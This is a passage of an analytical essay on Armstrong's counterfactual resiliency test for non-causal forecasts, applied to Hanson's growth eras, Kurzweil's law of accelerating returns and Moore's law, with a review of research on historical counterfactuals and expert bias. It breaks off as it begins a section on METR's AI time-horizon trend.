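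A hindcast also can't test whether a trend will lead to an event that has never happened. The forecaster who expects faster computers to lead to human-level AI could test her speed trend on decades of data, but she would have no past case in which faster computers led to it.

A pattern with very few instances can't be tested this way. Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least four past changes, because with only three the m − 3 in their formula is zero and the expected error is infinite. Four changes require five data points, and checking the forecast requires a sixth. With the five past changes that Farmer and Lafond used, 38 years of data on transistors yield 528 hindcasts, while seven years yield one and six yield none. They made up for their short histories by combining many technologies, but a pattern in all of human history has no others to combine it with. Hanson's growth model, which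 predicts the next great economic change from a handful of earlier ones, relies on a pattern of this kind, so its critics need another way to test it.

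## The counterfactual resiliency test: how it works

Critics have little to dispute in Hanson's growth model, because it leaves out whatever made economic growth speed up in the past. A causal account of the same history is easier to dispute because critics can check each step. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published one in which growth sped up for 10,000 years because extra output led to more people, more capital and better technology, which together produced still more output. In this account, the feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when rising output stopped producing larger populations. A critic could check that step by looking at birth rates.

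Arguments about non-causal models tend to end in stalemate. The critic says that the forecaster has grouped unrelated events together, and the forecaster replies that the critic is ignoring what those events have in common. Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, wanted a better basis for judgment than each side's private impressions, and proposed a test that uses imagined alternative histories.

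### Two ways to change history

Armstrong describes the test with four letters. A model M takes past trends T and makes a prediction P. The real outcome is O. M uses nothing except T, so P changes only if T does. The critic looks for a plausible alternative history of one of two kinds:

1. O changes while T stays the same. The model makes the same prediction as before, and the prediction is now wrong.
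2. T changes while O stays the same. The model now makes a different prediction about an outcome that hasn't changed.

If T and O can easily fail to match like this, their match in our own history may be a coincidence. The alternative histories have to fit the best available knowledge of how the world works, so a critic can use geology, epidemiology or economics to challenge a model that includes none of them.

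Armstrong's first example is deliberately silly. Someone claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517, whatever happened elsewhere. To change O, Armstrong imagines huge asteroids hitting the English Channel, or a deadly bird flu spreading from Asiatic Russia. Luther still publishes his theses in 1517, but the West is too weakened to dominate the world.

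He changes T by moving a Luther-like figure to 1217. The medieval church could have started selling indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin) earlier, and someone could have protested. In this scenario, the church ignores or burns him, and the rest of European history goes on much as it actually did.

| History | Theses appear (T) | Predicted dominance (P) | Actual dominance (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
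| Ours | 1517 | By 1917 | By 1917 |
| Asteroids hit the Channel | 1517 | By 1917 | Not for many centuries, if ever |
| An early Luther fails | 1217 | By 1617 | By 1917 |

Armstrong lets the believer object that the claim obviously didn't cover asteroids, just as people who agree to meet tomorrow don't add "unless there's a nuclear war". The believer can also argue that Luther mattered because he had printing presses, an educated public and rulers willing to defy the church, none of which the figure in 1217 would have, and that a Europe in which the theses made sense in 1217 would be too different to return to its usual course.

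These replies are reasonable, but they change the claim. It now depends on printing, literacy and politics, so a historian can ask whether those conditions would have been enough without Luther. Armstrong thinks the test is likely to improve the debate in this way even when a model passes it.

### What the critic may change

Armstrong and Sotala allow changes to anything the model doesn't include. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates the falling cost of solar panels without mentioning government subsidies. A critic may imagine a history without subsidies and ask whether costs would still have fallen. If the forecaster had written "as long as subsidies continue", the critic couldn't use that history against her, but her forecast also wouldn't apply if governments withdrew the subsidies.

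This rule alone would let a critic refute any model by imagining an asteroid strike. One reader of Armstrong's post complained that he had used disasters against Hanson and Kurzweil but not against Moore's law. Armstrong answered that he had used only the kinds of events implicit in each model. If a model covers a period in which certain events occurred, but gives them no causal role, the critic may add or remove events of that kind. Kurzweil's law covers the whole history of life, including its meteor strikes, so a few more shouldn't matter if the law is right. Hanson's model covers pandemics and times when the human population became very small. Moore's law covers only a few decades, which included recessions but no worldwide catastrophe.

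Another reader asked how to judge whether an alternative history was plausible. Armstrong replied by describing the test as an exchange between a model's supporters and a critic. The supporters claim that events had to happen roughly as they did, for reasons nobody understands. The critic describes a history that seems consistent with the model but turns out differently, and gives causes for the difference. The supporters must then abandon the model, show that the history isn't consistent with it, or show that the causes wouldn't have had that effect.

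### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000), Hanson fitted a curve to two million years of world product, the total value of what people produce. Only two of his 54 data points are from before 10,000 BC. The early figures are really population estimates, because income per person stayed close to subsistence for most of history.

Hanson described this history as a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The table shows the version he preferred in May 2000. The speed-up is the previous era's doubling time divided by the new era's.

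| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 (estimate) | 144 times | Unfinished |

The doublings in the first row are of brain size, since there was no economy to measure. World product was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to the slow change from farming to industry, which he said was still under way.

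To forecast how fast the next era will grow, Hanson assumed that it would bring a speed-up like one of the earlier ones. If it matches industry's, the new doubling time is

6.3 years / 144 ≈ 16 days, or 2.3 weeks

The other two speed-ups give 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. To forecast the date, he assumed that industry would dominate for as many doublings as an earlier era did. Using farming's 7.6 gives

2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 ≈ 2068

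Hanson's own figure is 2067, presumably because he didn't round his inputs. Hunting gives 2075 and brain growth 2120. These dates depend heavily on what he chose to count. When he counted all the growth that industry had added, including growth before it became dominant, farming gave 1976 and hunting gave 1996, both of which had already passed.

The forecast also changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) predicted a new era within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 paper, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

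Hanson did run a hindcast using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that world product would grow 22-fold by 2000, and a simpler model that adds four growth curves together predicted 35-fold. World product actually grew 37-fold. This is a fair test of how well the curves describe growth within the industrial era, but it can't show that another era will follow. Growth since then has not sped up as he expected. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still thought the doubling time was slowly falling from about 15 years towards six. But Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, dates the latest doubling to 2000–2019, a span of 19 years.

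Hanson acknowledged that his approach treats only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history as fundamental. It assumes that the others were mostly irrelevant, or that something of similar size would have happened at about the same time anyway. Armstrong's test challenges this assumption.

Armstrong starts with T. A harsher climate or a different arrangement of continents could have kept people hunting far longer. More nutritious crops, a collapse in the supply of game, and hundreds of species suitable for domestication instead of 30 to 40 could have brought farming much sooner. The ancient Greeks had mathematicians and simple steam engines, so perhaps a Greek city could have begun to industrialise. Crop blight or scarce coal would have changed how fast economies grew.

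He then keeps T and changes O. He assumes that Hanson's next era depends on human-level AI or brain emulations. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice for copying. If decision-making took place in one small, separable part of the brain, engineers might have needed to copy only that part. Armstrong thinks emulations could then have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s. If brains were more delicate, copying them could have been impossible. None of these changes would affect the dates of farming or industry, so Hanson's method would give the same forecast in every case.

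Armstrong concludes that the model fails, but some of his changes do more damage than others. Suppose better crops had let farming take over 5,000 years earlier, while industry arrived when it did. Farming would have had another 5.5 doublings, and the forecast based on it would move from 2068 to

2020 + 13.1 × 6.3 ≈ 2103

It is hard to see why earlier crops should delay AI by 35 years, so this counts against the forecast date. It doesn't affect the forecast of how fast growth will be in the next era, because that forecast uses only the growth rates.

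The Greek example is less convincing. If industry had begun 2,000 years earlier, AI would probably have arrived much earlier too, and T and O would have moved together, as they do in the model. To refute the model, Armstrong would have to show that an early start would have changed the time between industry and AI.

The changes to the brain meet the test's requirements better because they don't alter the economic record. But emulations in the 1960s would have needed computers able to run them, so Armstrong has to assume that the brain is simpler as well as easier to slice. Even if brains were impossible to copy, the forecast would be wrong only if engineers also failed to build AI some other way.

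### Kurzweil's law, broad and narrow

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil proposed a Law of Accelerating Returns. In its broad form, it covers the evolution of life, the development of technology and the growth of computing power. He thought all three were accelerating for the same reason. Armstrong's post treated the law as a non-causal model, but he and his colleagues later called it causal because Kurzweil meant it to explain these trends as well as describe them. They still tested it with alternative histories because it leaves out most of the events that could have changed its dates.

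The broad law covers so much history that a critic can find many counterfactuals to test it against. Meteor impacts, changes in the sun's output or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life on Earth by millions or billions of years. A second and worse Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can lose technologies they once had. In his post, Armstrong also suggests imagining that the huge Toba volcanic eruption, about 74,000 years ago, killed every human.

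Accepting that the law sets the pace of these developments means rejecting widely accepted theories about planets, evolution and societies. Armstrong and colleagues looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who agreed with Kurzweil and found none. Because Kurzweil is not an expert in those subjects, they conclude that the law is "almost certainly in error" and best read as a literary device.

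They judge the law very differently when it is narrowed to the claim that computing has been improving exponentially and will continue to do so. This claim is close to Kurzweil's own work as an inventor and computer engineer. They could find few plausible histories in which technological civilisation survived the previous fifty years but computing didn't follow some kind of exponential curve.

Most of Kurzweil's technology forecasts rest on the narrow form of the law. If an asteroid had delayed the first mammals, that would have no bearing on whether a chip in 2009 would be faster than one in 1999. So a reader can reject the broad law and still take those forecasts seriously. But forecasting a "singularity", an explosion of growth, from the history of life requires the broad law, and good predictions about computers don't make that law any more credible.

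### Why Moore's law was hard to break

Armstrong tried the same approach on Moore's law and struggled to find a change that would have broken it. He imagined that engineers had lacked certain transistor designs, that silicon was scarce, that the chip maker Intel had gone bankrupt early, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips. None of these changes would clearly have stopped the doubling. If Intel had failed, for example, its competitors would still have had customers who wanted better chips.

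The law had also survived large changes in what computers were made of and what people used them for. A possible reason, according to LessWrong's short entry on the test, is that many factors contribute to the doubling, so changing any one of them has a limited effect. By contrast, changing the date of one revolution changes a large part of Hanson's data.

Armstrong admits that some trivial change might have thrown Moore's law off course, but says nobody knows what that change would be. Armstrong and colleagues also say that the lack of agreement about why the law works makes it harder to break. A model can therefore pass the test partly because its critics know too little about the subject, which makes a pass weaker evidence than it may seem.

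Which version of Moore's law the critic tests also matters. Armstrong's post mentions processing speed and hard disk size, while the usual version counts transistors. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post about forecasting methods, gives an example in which someone who understood the physics could expect the speed version to break down around 2005, because the energy needed for each computation wasn't falling as quickly as computations per second were rising. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that clock speeds had already levelled off while transistor density was still increasing. A forecaster whose prediction depended on faster processors would have been wrong to rely on the transistor trend.

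The test eventually revealed an assumption behind Moore's law. Real recessions seemed to have had no effect on the law, so Armstrong considered political change. He found some evidence that computers in communist states had not followed it, so a worldwide communist takeover might have broken the law, or shown that it needed the qualifier "in a market economy". Armstrong and Sotala say the law depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

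This case is stronger than most of Armstrong's examples because the Soviet Union really existed, so nobody has to imagine what its computers were like. But the evidence is less clear than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues report that some people have argued that Soviet computers didn't follow Moore's law. They are more confident that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, but computers that are always ten years behind can still double in performance every two years. If performance doubled only every three years, it would grow about 100-fold in two decades, compared with about 1,000-fold at the usual rate. Only the slower doubling would show that Moore's law needed a market economy.

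### From refuting a model to locating a disagreement

Armstrong's post said that if a critic could change O without changing T, or T without changing O, this was "a strong indication that the model doesn't work". LessWrong's entry makes the stronger claim that the model "must be flawed", but only if the alternative histories are likely.

The papers claim less. Armstrong and Sotala say that the purpose is to find "the nodes of disagreement", and warn critics against ruling out models by appealing to their own favourite theory of history. Suppose a critic believes that Protestantism was essential to the industrial revolution, and that it was a fluke that happened only because of Luther. In that case the date of the industrial revolution was also a fluke, and Hanson's pattern depends on an accident. But the critic has only shown that this theory conflicts with Hanson's model. Armstrong and colleagues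 list three things that such a conflict can mean:

1. The model is false. Industry could easily have arrived at another time or not at all, so the pattern of dates can't support a forecast.
2. The belief about history is false. Perhaps Protestantism would have appeared without Luther, or industry didn't need it.
3. The model contains an unstated assumption. Hanson's model works only if Protestantism was either inevitable or unnecessary for industry, although he never said so.

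The critic can usually show that the assumption exists without knowing whether it is true. Historians can then investigate that specific assumption, and their findings should decide whether to give up the model or the belief about history. Sometimes the forecaster can just add the assumption as a condition, as with Moore's law and the market economy.

The weaker claim is easier to defend, but Armstrong and colleagues don't always keep to it. Their verdict on Kurzweil's broad law is close to a refutation. In that case, the beliefs that conflict with the law come from well-established sciences, so they are much less likely to be wrong than a theory about Luther. A failed test should count against a model only to the extent that the critic's account of history is more credible than the model.

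### What the test can do to a probability

Neither the post nor the papers attach numbers to the test. The calculation below uses invented figures and is not Armstrong's. A forecaster extends a trend in chip performance and gives a 90% chance that chips will reach a certain speed by 2035. Her model ignores trade policy. A critic thinks there is a 40% chance that trade restrictions will split the industry, and that if they do, chips will have only a 20% chance of reaching that speed by 2035.

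To be as generous as possible to the forecaster, assume that success is certain if there are no restrictions. The highest probability she can justify is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%

However well the trend has fitted the past, she can keep her 90% only by disputing one of the critic's two numbers. She could argue that the chance of restrictions is at most 12.5%, or that chips would have at least a 75% chance of reaching the speed despite the restrictions. They would then be arguing about trade policy or chip manufacturing, on which there is evidence, instead of whether the trend looks convincing.

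The same arithmetic explains why a probability calculated from a model can be far too confident. Roodman fitted a model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the world economy, with random shocks along the way. An epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years wouldn't invalidate the model, because it treats our history as one of many that the same probabilistic law could have produced. In the model's projections, world product explodes to infinity, with a median date of 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe that output can become infinite, and uses the result to question the assumption that growth will stay steady. But if there is even a 1% chance that the law has stopped holding, and no such explosion would happen without it, the probability of an explosion can't exceed 99%.

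The limit of 68% applies only when we don't know the state of the ignored factor. We know that Europe had coal and that humans did not descend from a hibernating species. The alternatives have zero probability, so imagining them puts no limit on a forecast made today. For settled history, we instead use the test to check whether T is evidence for O at all.

Suppose we could list 200 equally plausible histories, 100 with the same pattern of growth eras as ours and 100 with a different one. If AI arrives within three centuries of the start of industry in 45 histories of each group, seeing the pattern should not change our probability that AI arrives that soon. If it arrives that soon in 60 of the histories with our pattern and 30 of the others, seeing the pattern should raise our probability from 45% to 60%.

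Even in that second case, a critic could describe 40 histories in which the pattern is present and AI doesn't arrive in time, and 30 in which AI arrives in time without the pattern. Finding one or several such histories therefore shows only that the pattern doesn't guarantee the outcome, and Hanson never claimed that it did. A model could still be useful despite them. To show that the growth eras are no guide to AI, a critic has to argue that AI would have followed industry about as quickly whatever the earlier eras had looked like. Armstrong comes closest to this argument when he says that something has gone wrong if plate tectonics and the number of easily domesticated species affect how long after the industrial revolution people develop brain emulations.

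## Can judgements about alternative histories be trusted?

A critic may argue that AI would have followed industry about as quickly no matter what the earlier growth eras had looked like. This is a claim about histories that never happened, so nobody can check it by observation. Readers raised this and several other problems in comments on Armstrong's 2012 post, and some of his replies are much better than others.

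### What Armstrong's readers objected to

The reader who asked Armstrong how to judge plausibility suspected that the test depended only on the critic's opinion. People turn to non-causal models because they lack a good causal model of the subject, so it seems odd to test those models with causal reasoning. Armstrong answered that a model's supporters can dispute the critic's causal claims. This works when we understand one event better than we understand history as a whole. For example, we can be confident that a huge asteroid landing in the English Channel would have wrecked Europe's economy, even if we can't forecast economies. The answer is weaker when nobody understands the causes. Armstrong also imagined human brains with a small, separable part for making decisions, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of evolution producing such brains.

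Another reader pointed out that a non-causal model still assumes that something causes the trend, without specifying what. That unspecified cause might rule out the alternative history, however natural that history seems. Armstrong replied that the model would then conflict with our beliefs about causes. His reply concedes most of the objection, since such a conflict doesn't show whether the model or our beliefs are wrong.

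In the comments under *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, a reader responded to Armstrong's imagined history in which farming started much earlier. The reader said that humans hunted and gathered for a couple of million years, then invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. If this was no coincidence, something determined when farming began. Other readers suggested the end of the last ice age, but the first reader objected that farming began far from the ice and in very different climates. Armstrong accepted that the pattern supported Hanson's model and made its dates harder to shift. If climate did determine the date, better crops alone would not have made farming start earlier.

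Armstrong tested each model only with the kinds of event that occurred in the period it covers. This is his better answer to the complaint that he spared Moore's law the disasters he used on Kurzweil's and Hanson's models. The rule is fair, because anyone who proposes a model covering more history is making a larger claim. But it also lets a model of a short period pass without being tested against events that may happen later. Moore's law dates from 1965, and no world war interrupted its first half-century, so its passing the test doesn't show how chip production would fare in one.

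The reader also objected that Moore's law had more data, counting one case for the Luther theory, four for Hanson and about 25 for Moore. Armstrong replied that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models include Moore's law in their data, so they have at least as many cases. This reply fails because, as someone else in the thread explained, Hanson's pattern relates whole eras to one another, so each case is an era or a change between eras. More figures on computers add detail to the industrial era without adding another era.

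Still, a large number of cases can't replace the test. If a firm has had steady sales for 25 years, but all to one customer, we only have to imagine that customer going bankrupt to see how fragile those sales are.

Armstrong never directly answered the objection that an industrial revolution in ancient Greece would barely change Hanson's forecast. The reader guessed that starting industry two thousand years early might move the arrival of brain emulations by a decade. Hanson's own figures support the guess. Farming doubled the economy every 909 years, so cutting its era by 2,000 years removes 2.2 doublings. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as farming did, at 6.3 years each, the wait between industry and the next era shrinks by

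2.2 × 6.3 ≈ 14 years

Hanson's possible dates already ranged from 2067 to 2120, so 14 years makes little difference. Armstrong said elsewhere in the thread that different growth rates and starting times were enough to break the model. They could break a model meant to give exact dates, but Hanson's model was not meant to do that.

### Greek factories under six criteria

Political scientists have argued for decades about what makes a counterfactual worth taking seriously. In 1996 Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) lists and criticises them. The table applies the criteria to Armstrong's suggestion that a Greek city could have industrialised.

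| Criterion | What it requires | Industry begins in ancient Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows from it | Weak: "industry" could mean a few steam pumps or centuries of fast growth |
| Cotenability | The principles linking the change to its result must fit the change and one another | Weak: whatever brought early factories would probably have brought early computers |
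| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few well-established facts as possible | Poor: fuel, metals, machining and finance would all have to be different |
| Theoretical consistency | The links must agree with well-established theory | Poor: the Greeks had little economic reason to replace animals with engines |
| Statistical consistency | The links must agree with well-established statistics | Unclear: one industrial revolution gives no rate to compare with |
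| Projectability | The links must imply something testable that holds elsewhere | Poor: many inventions had to wait for materials long after people had the idea |

The Greeks knew the principle of the steam turbine, but a reader with detailed knowledge of engines explained why that wasn't enough to start an industrial revolution. Animals walking in a circle could turn an axle using less fuel than an early steam engine. Engines became worthwhile only when coal mines supplied a cheap fuel that animals couldn't eat. Engine builders also needed strong, affordable iron to hold the pressure and accurate machining to make parts fit tightly. Another reader added that early modern Europeans had joint-stock companies to pay for large ventures. This reader thought the industrial revolution could more plausibly have come early in China, but only by a few centuries.

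The same reader gave an example from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the aether, a substance that physicists thought carried light, and found no sign of it. Someone could have thought of the experiment a century earlier, but the instrument needed very finely made screws that probably no one in 1787 could have made. If discoveries usually depend on tools in this way, a critic can't make industry arrive earlier in an alternative history just by giving a Greek city the right ideas.

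Cotenability is the biggest problem for Armstrong's argument, as a dispute about American railways illustrates. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because Americans would have invented motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that if a theory of invention implies that cars would have arrived 50 years early, it should imply that railways would have been invented too. Similarly, a theory that implies the Greeks would have had factories should also imply that computers would have come early.

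Virmajoki thinks Elster's requirement is too strict. We can ask how badly a crash would have hurt someone at a lower speed without explaining why the driver slowed down, and Virmajoki thinks we can likewise remove the railways and ask what would have followed. A critic could add Greek factories in the same way. But she would still have to say how long factories take to lead to computers, and she has no reason to think the Greeks would have needed until the twenty-first century.

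Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, doubts that one can realistically change a single event and hold the rest of history constant. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the US presidential election of 1960. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent American forces to support the failing invasion of Cuba in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba in which to put missiles, and so no reason for an air strike.

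Long chains of events are improbable even when each step seems reasonable. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and invents a new style, which other artists copy. Their work weakens romanticism and then nationalism, and the world wars never happen. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. Greek industrialisation would have needed fuel, iron, machining, finance and a market, so it may have been no more likely.

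A critic of Hanson's model has an easier task than Lebow's example suggests, because any early industrial revolution would support the criticism. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to one, each with a 3% chance, the chance of an early revolution would be 30%. The critic should therefore estimate how likely industry was to start at a very different time, instead of defending one vivid story about Greece.

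Lebow also separates counterfactuals that could easily have happened from those that need a miracle. Archduke Franz Ferdinand would probably have survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914 if his driver had not taken a wrong turn. For the Cold War to have happened without nuclear weapons, a century of science would have to have gone differently. Lebow thinks counterfactuals that need a miracle are still useful for examining a theory. Armstrong's scenario, in which humans descend from a hibernating species, is one of these. It can reveal that Hanson's method ignores how hard brains are to copy, but it can't show that the method's forecast is improbable.

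Lebow considers many of the proposed criteria unworkable in history because it has few established laws to derive anything from. He points out that the most believable turning points are accidents, such as illnesses and undelivered messages, which no political theory covers. He is right that a good counterfactual doesn't have to come from a theory. But the critic still needs some reliable knowledge of what would follow the accident, and the Greek example is weak on that point.

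### Experts and near misses

Historians' and political scientists' theories affect their judgements about what could have happened, even though they know far more about it than most people. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about claims that history had nearly gone another way. They tended to reject claims that undermined their preferred explanation of the past, and were more willing to accept claims that excused their own forecasts as almost right. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who liked simple explanations and firm answers.

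Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same resistance among experts committed to a covering law, a general rule used to explain particular events. Lebow describes a related survey in which the strongest believers in theories of international relations were the most likely to argue that later events would have returned history to its actual course. A supporter of Hanson's growth eras might similarly argue that if Britain hadn't industrialised, the Netherlands soon would have. That may be true, but we should expect supporters to argue this even if it were false.

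The wording of a question also affects how open the past seems. In one experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts thought there was substantially more room for a different outcome when they answered the question about violent endings.

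An expert who gives a peaceful ending a 90% chance should give all violent endings together 10%. If she says 25% when asked about the violent endings directly, her answers add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong.

Describing the alternatives in detail makes this worse. According to Lebow, experts judged the outcome of the missile crisis more open when the researchers spelled out how it could have gone differently. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues found something similar in the 1970s. People who read invented accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy rated those outcomes as more likely than other people did. The effect persisted when the researchers told everyone that the accounts were hypothetical.

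Suppose a historian gives a 10% chance that industry would have begun outside Europe by 1900. When asked separately about China, India, Japan and the Ottoman Empire, she gives each 5%, for a total of 20%. Splitting the question by place has doubled her estimate, though she has learned nothing new about any of them.

This is a serious problem for Armstrong's test, because he judged resilience by how easily he could change each model's components. He described more than ten ways to disturb the data behind Hanson's model, some of them in detail, but asked roughly half a dozen quick questions about Moore's law. Part of the difference he saw in resilience may come from the amount of detail. It would be fairer to spend equal effort on breaking each model, and to write down an overall probability of breaking it before listing specific ways to do so.

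People also make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that once we know how something turned out, we find it hard to remember how uncertain it was. Lebow therefore recommends imagining vivid counterfactuals, using one bias to reduce the other. This probably helps people who think the past was inevitable. But we have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel exactly, so the resulting probabilities are still unreliable.

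Counterfactuals are better at revealing what people assume. Lebow (2009) argues that they bring out assumptions so familiar that we no longer notice them. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether Soviet communism would have developed differently if Lenin had lived longer. But in arguing about it, they have had to state what they assume about Stalin and the Communist Party, and they have since looked for evidence on those assumptions. This supports the modest use of Armstrong's test, to find out where people disagree, but not its use to refute a model when the critic's main evidence is that an alternative history seems plausible.

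Two precautions would make these judgements more trustworthy. Researchers could ask historians how likely an event was without telling them which model it affects, and could also ask how likely its opposite was. If the two probabilities add up to far more than 100%, the historians' estimates are too unreliable to use.

### Letting chance write the histories

Roodman's model of economic growth avoids some of these problems because it uses random shocks to calculate alternative histories and assigns a probability to each range of histories.

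Suppose, as a much simpler model, that in each century the world economy has a 50% chance of doubling and otherwise stays the same size. Over ten centuries we should expect five doublings, but about one history in six will have three or fewer. A critic who imagines a plague that limits growth to three doublings is therefore describing an outcome the model already allows for. If the real record showed no doublings, that would be strong evidence against the model, because the chance of that outcome under the model is only 1 in 1,024.

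Hanson's method has no such range built in, so it isn't clear how far industry's date would have to move before the critic had a valid objection. Roodman's approach provides an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. But every history such a model generates follows the same law. The coin-tossing model can produce a bad millennium, but not a world in which the chance of doubling falls permanently to 10%. The broken feedback loop in Open Philanthropy's account of economic history is a change of this kind. To judge whether the law itself could have been different, we still need a critic who knows something about causes.

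Researchers can also run simulations to test whether a theory's assumptions produce the outcomes its supporters expect. Lebow describes one by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman. Many scholars thought that states would band together against any state that became too strong, so one state should rarely dominate the whole system. In Cederman's simulated histories, dominant states appeared regularly. The result challenges the scholars' reasoning, although the simulation is only as realistic as its rules.

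Armstrong called his test informal and subjective, and hoped to formalise it. His 2017 post, *The Outside View isn't magic*, returns to predictions from past cases and links to the original post. But no formal version of the test seems to have been published, and LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* still describes it in words.

The closest formal work, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), addresses a different problem, which is that machine-learning models can respond to details that should not matter. For example, a program that rates the emotional tone of a sentence might give a different rating when "he" becomes "she". Researchers can test for this by running the program on both sentences, and the paper uses causal inference to define what it means to pass. Armstrong's critic also changes something that a model ignores, but has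 to estimate the second result because history has run only once. A formal version of Armstrong's test would need probabilities for those estimates, and the experiments on experts show how hard it is to get good ones.

### Laws and accidents

The test depends on a distinction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the mid-twentieth century. Some regularities let us infer what would have happened in other circumstances, and others don't. Copper conducts electricity, so if this wooden spoon had been copper, it would have conducted too. Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but if someone had given him a Nike shirt, it would not have turned into an Adidas one. Both regularities may be true without exception, but the first reflects a law and the second is an accident.

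In these terms, Armstrong is asking whether Hanson's growth eras are more like copper or the shirts. A perfect fit to the past can't settle this, because the shirts fit perfectly too. This is the best philosophical reason for having the test.

However, Virmajoki identifies a circularity. We can define an accidental regularity as one that would have failed if the background conditions had been different. But to work out what would have happened under those conditions, we need to know which regularities are laws. Testing each regularity on new cases would break the circle, but it is hard to do conclusively. Every prediction also relies on extra assumptions, so when one fails, we can't be sure whether the regularity or an assumption was wrong. New cases can also take centuries to appear.

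Armstrong's asteroid example mostly avoids this difficulty because physicists have tested the relevant laws many times. A theory about why Greece didn't industrialise hasn't been tested like that, so a critic who relies on one may find that it fits history as accidentally as the pattern she is attacking.

Patterns in human behaviour can also break because people adapt to policies, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. A pattern that held under one policy may therefore fail under another. Suppose unemployment in a country has always fallen when inflation rose, because each firm mistook the general rise in prices for extra demand for its own products and hired more workers. If the government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms will learn to expect it and stop hiring. The old pattern would have kept giving good forecasts if the government had not tried to use it.

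Something similar may apply to Moore's law. A reader of Armstrong's post observed that the semiconductor industry used the law as a road map, so its accuracy was no surprise. When chipmakers and their suppliers all plan for the same pace, each has a reason to keep up with the others. Other readers replied that a plan can't be the whole explanation, because the industry could not have doubled performance every month just by planning to, and doctors would not have cured ageing by 2000 just by setting that goal in 1950.

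Both points are reasonable. A shared plan could keep progress steady within the range that engineering allows. The most informative alternative history might then be one in which the industry never adopted a road map, or adopted one and later stopped believing in it. Armstrong didn't try either change.

### Moore's law since the test

Later events can help us check Armstrong's favourable verdict on Moore's law. Clock speeds were already flat, and chip designers were getting more performance from processors that did several things at once. Growth in density soon slowed too at Intel, the company most closely associated with the law. In 2015 its chief executive said that the time between its chip generations had lengthened from two years to about two and a half. If each generation doubles density, that change reduces the increase over a decade from 32-fold to 16-fold.

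Cost is closest to what Moore described in his 1965 paper, which was about the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component. Chip factories have become far more expensive, and analysts disagree about whether the newest transistors are still cheaper than older ones. Using "Moore's law" in 2012 to forecast cheap computing therefore required a different assumption from using it to forecast transistor counts.

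The slowdown at Intel came because engineers were making parts so small that each further reduction was harder. It didn't require any of the changes Armstrong had imagined, such as a chip company failing or a government abolishing markets, and atoms would have been the same size in any alternative history. Varying the past can show whether a trend depended on luck, but it is a poor way to find a limit that the trend hasn't reached yet.

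A reader had raised this point in 2012, writing that progress must slow near physical limits because a reliable component must have some minimum size. Another replied that engineers had once wrongly thought telephone lines could carry no more than 9,600 bits per second. A forecaster needs to identify the particular limit that applies to her trend and estimate how many more doublings it allows, because neither the existence of limits in general nor past mistakes about them can settle the matter. For instance, if a part can shrink to a quarter of its present width before it stops working, about 16 times as many will fit in the same area. That leaves four doublings, or eight years at the traditional pace of two years per doubling, however resilient the trend has been.

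## Today's AI capability trends under the test

Many forecasts of AI progress now extend a newer trend than Moore's law. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task each system can complete, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every few months for several years. The trend is non-causal because a forecaster can extend it using only past horizons and their dates, without data on computing power, investment or the number of researchers.

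### How METR measures a horizon

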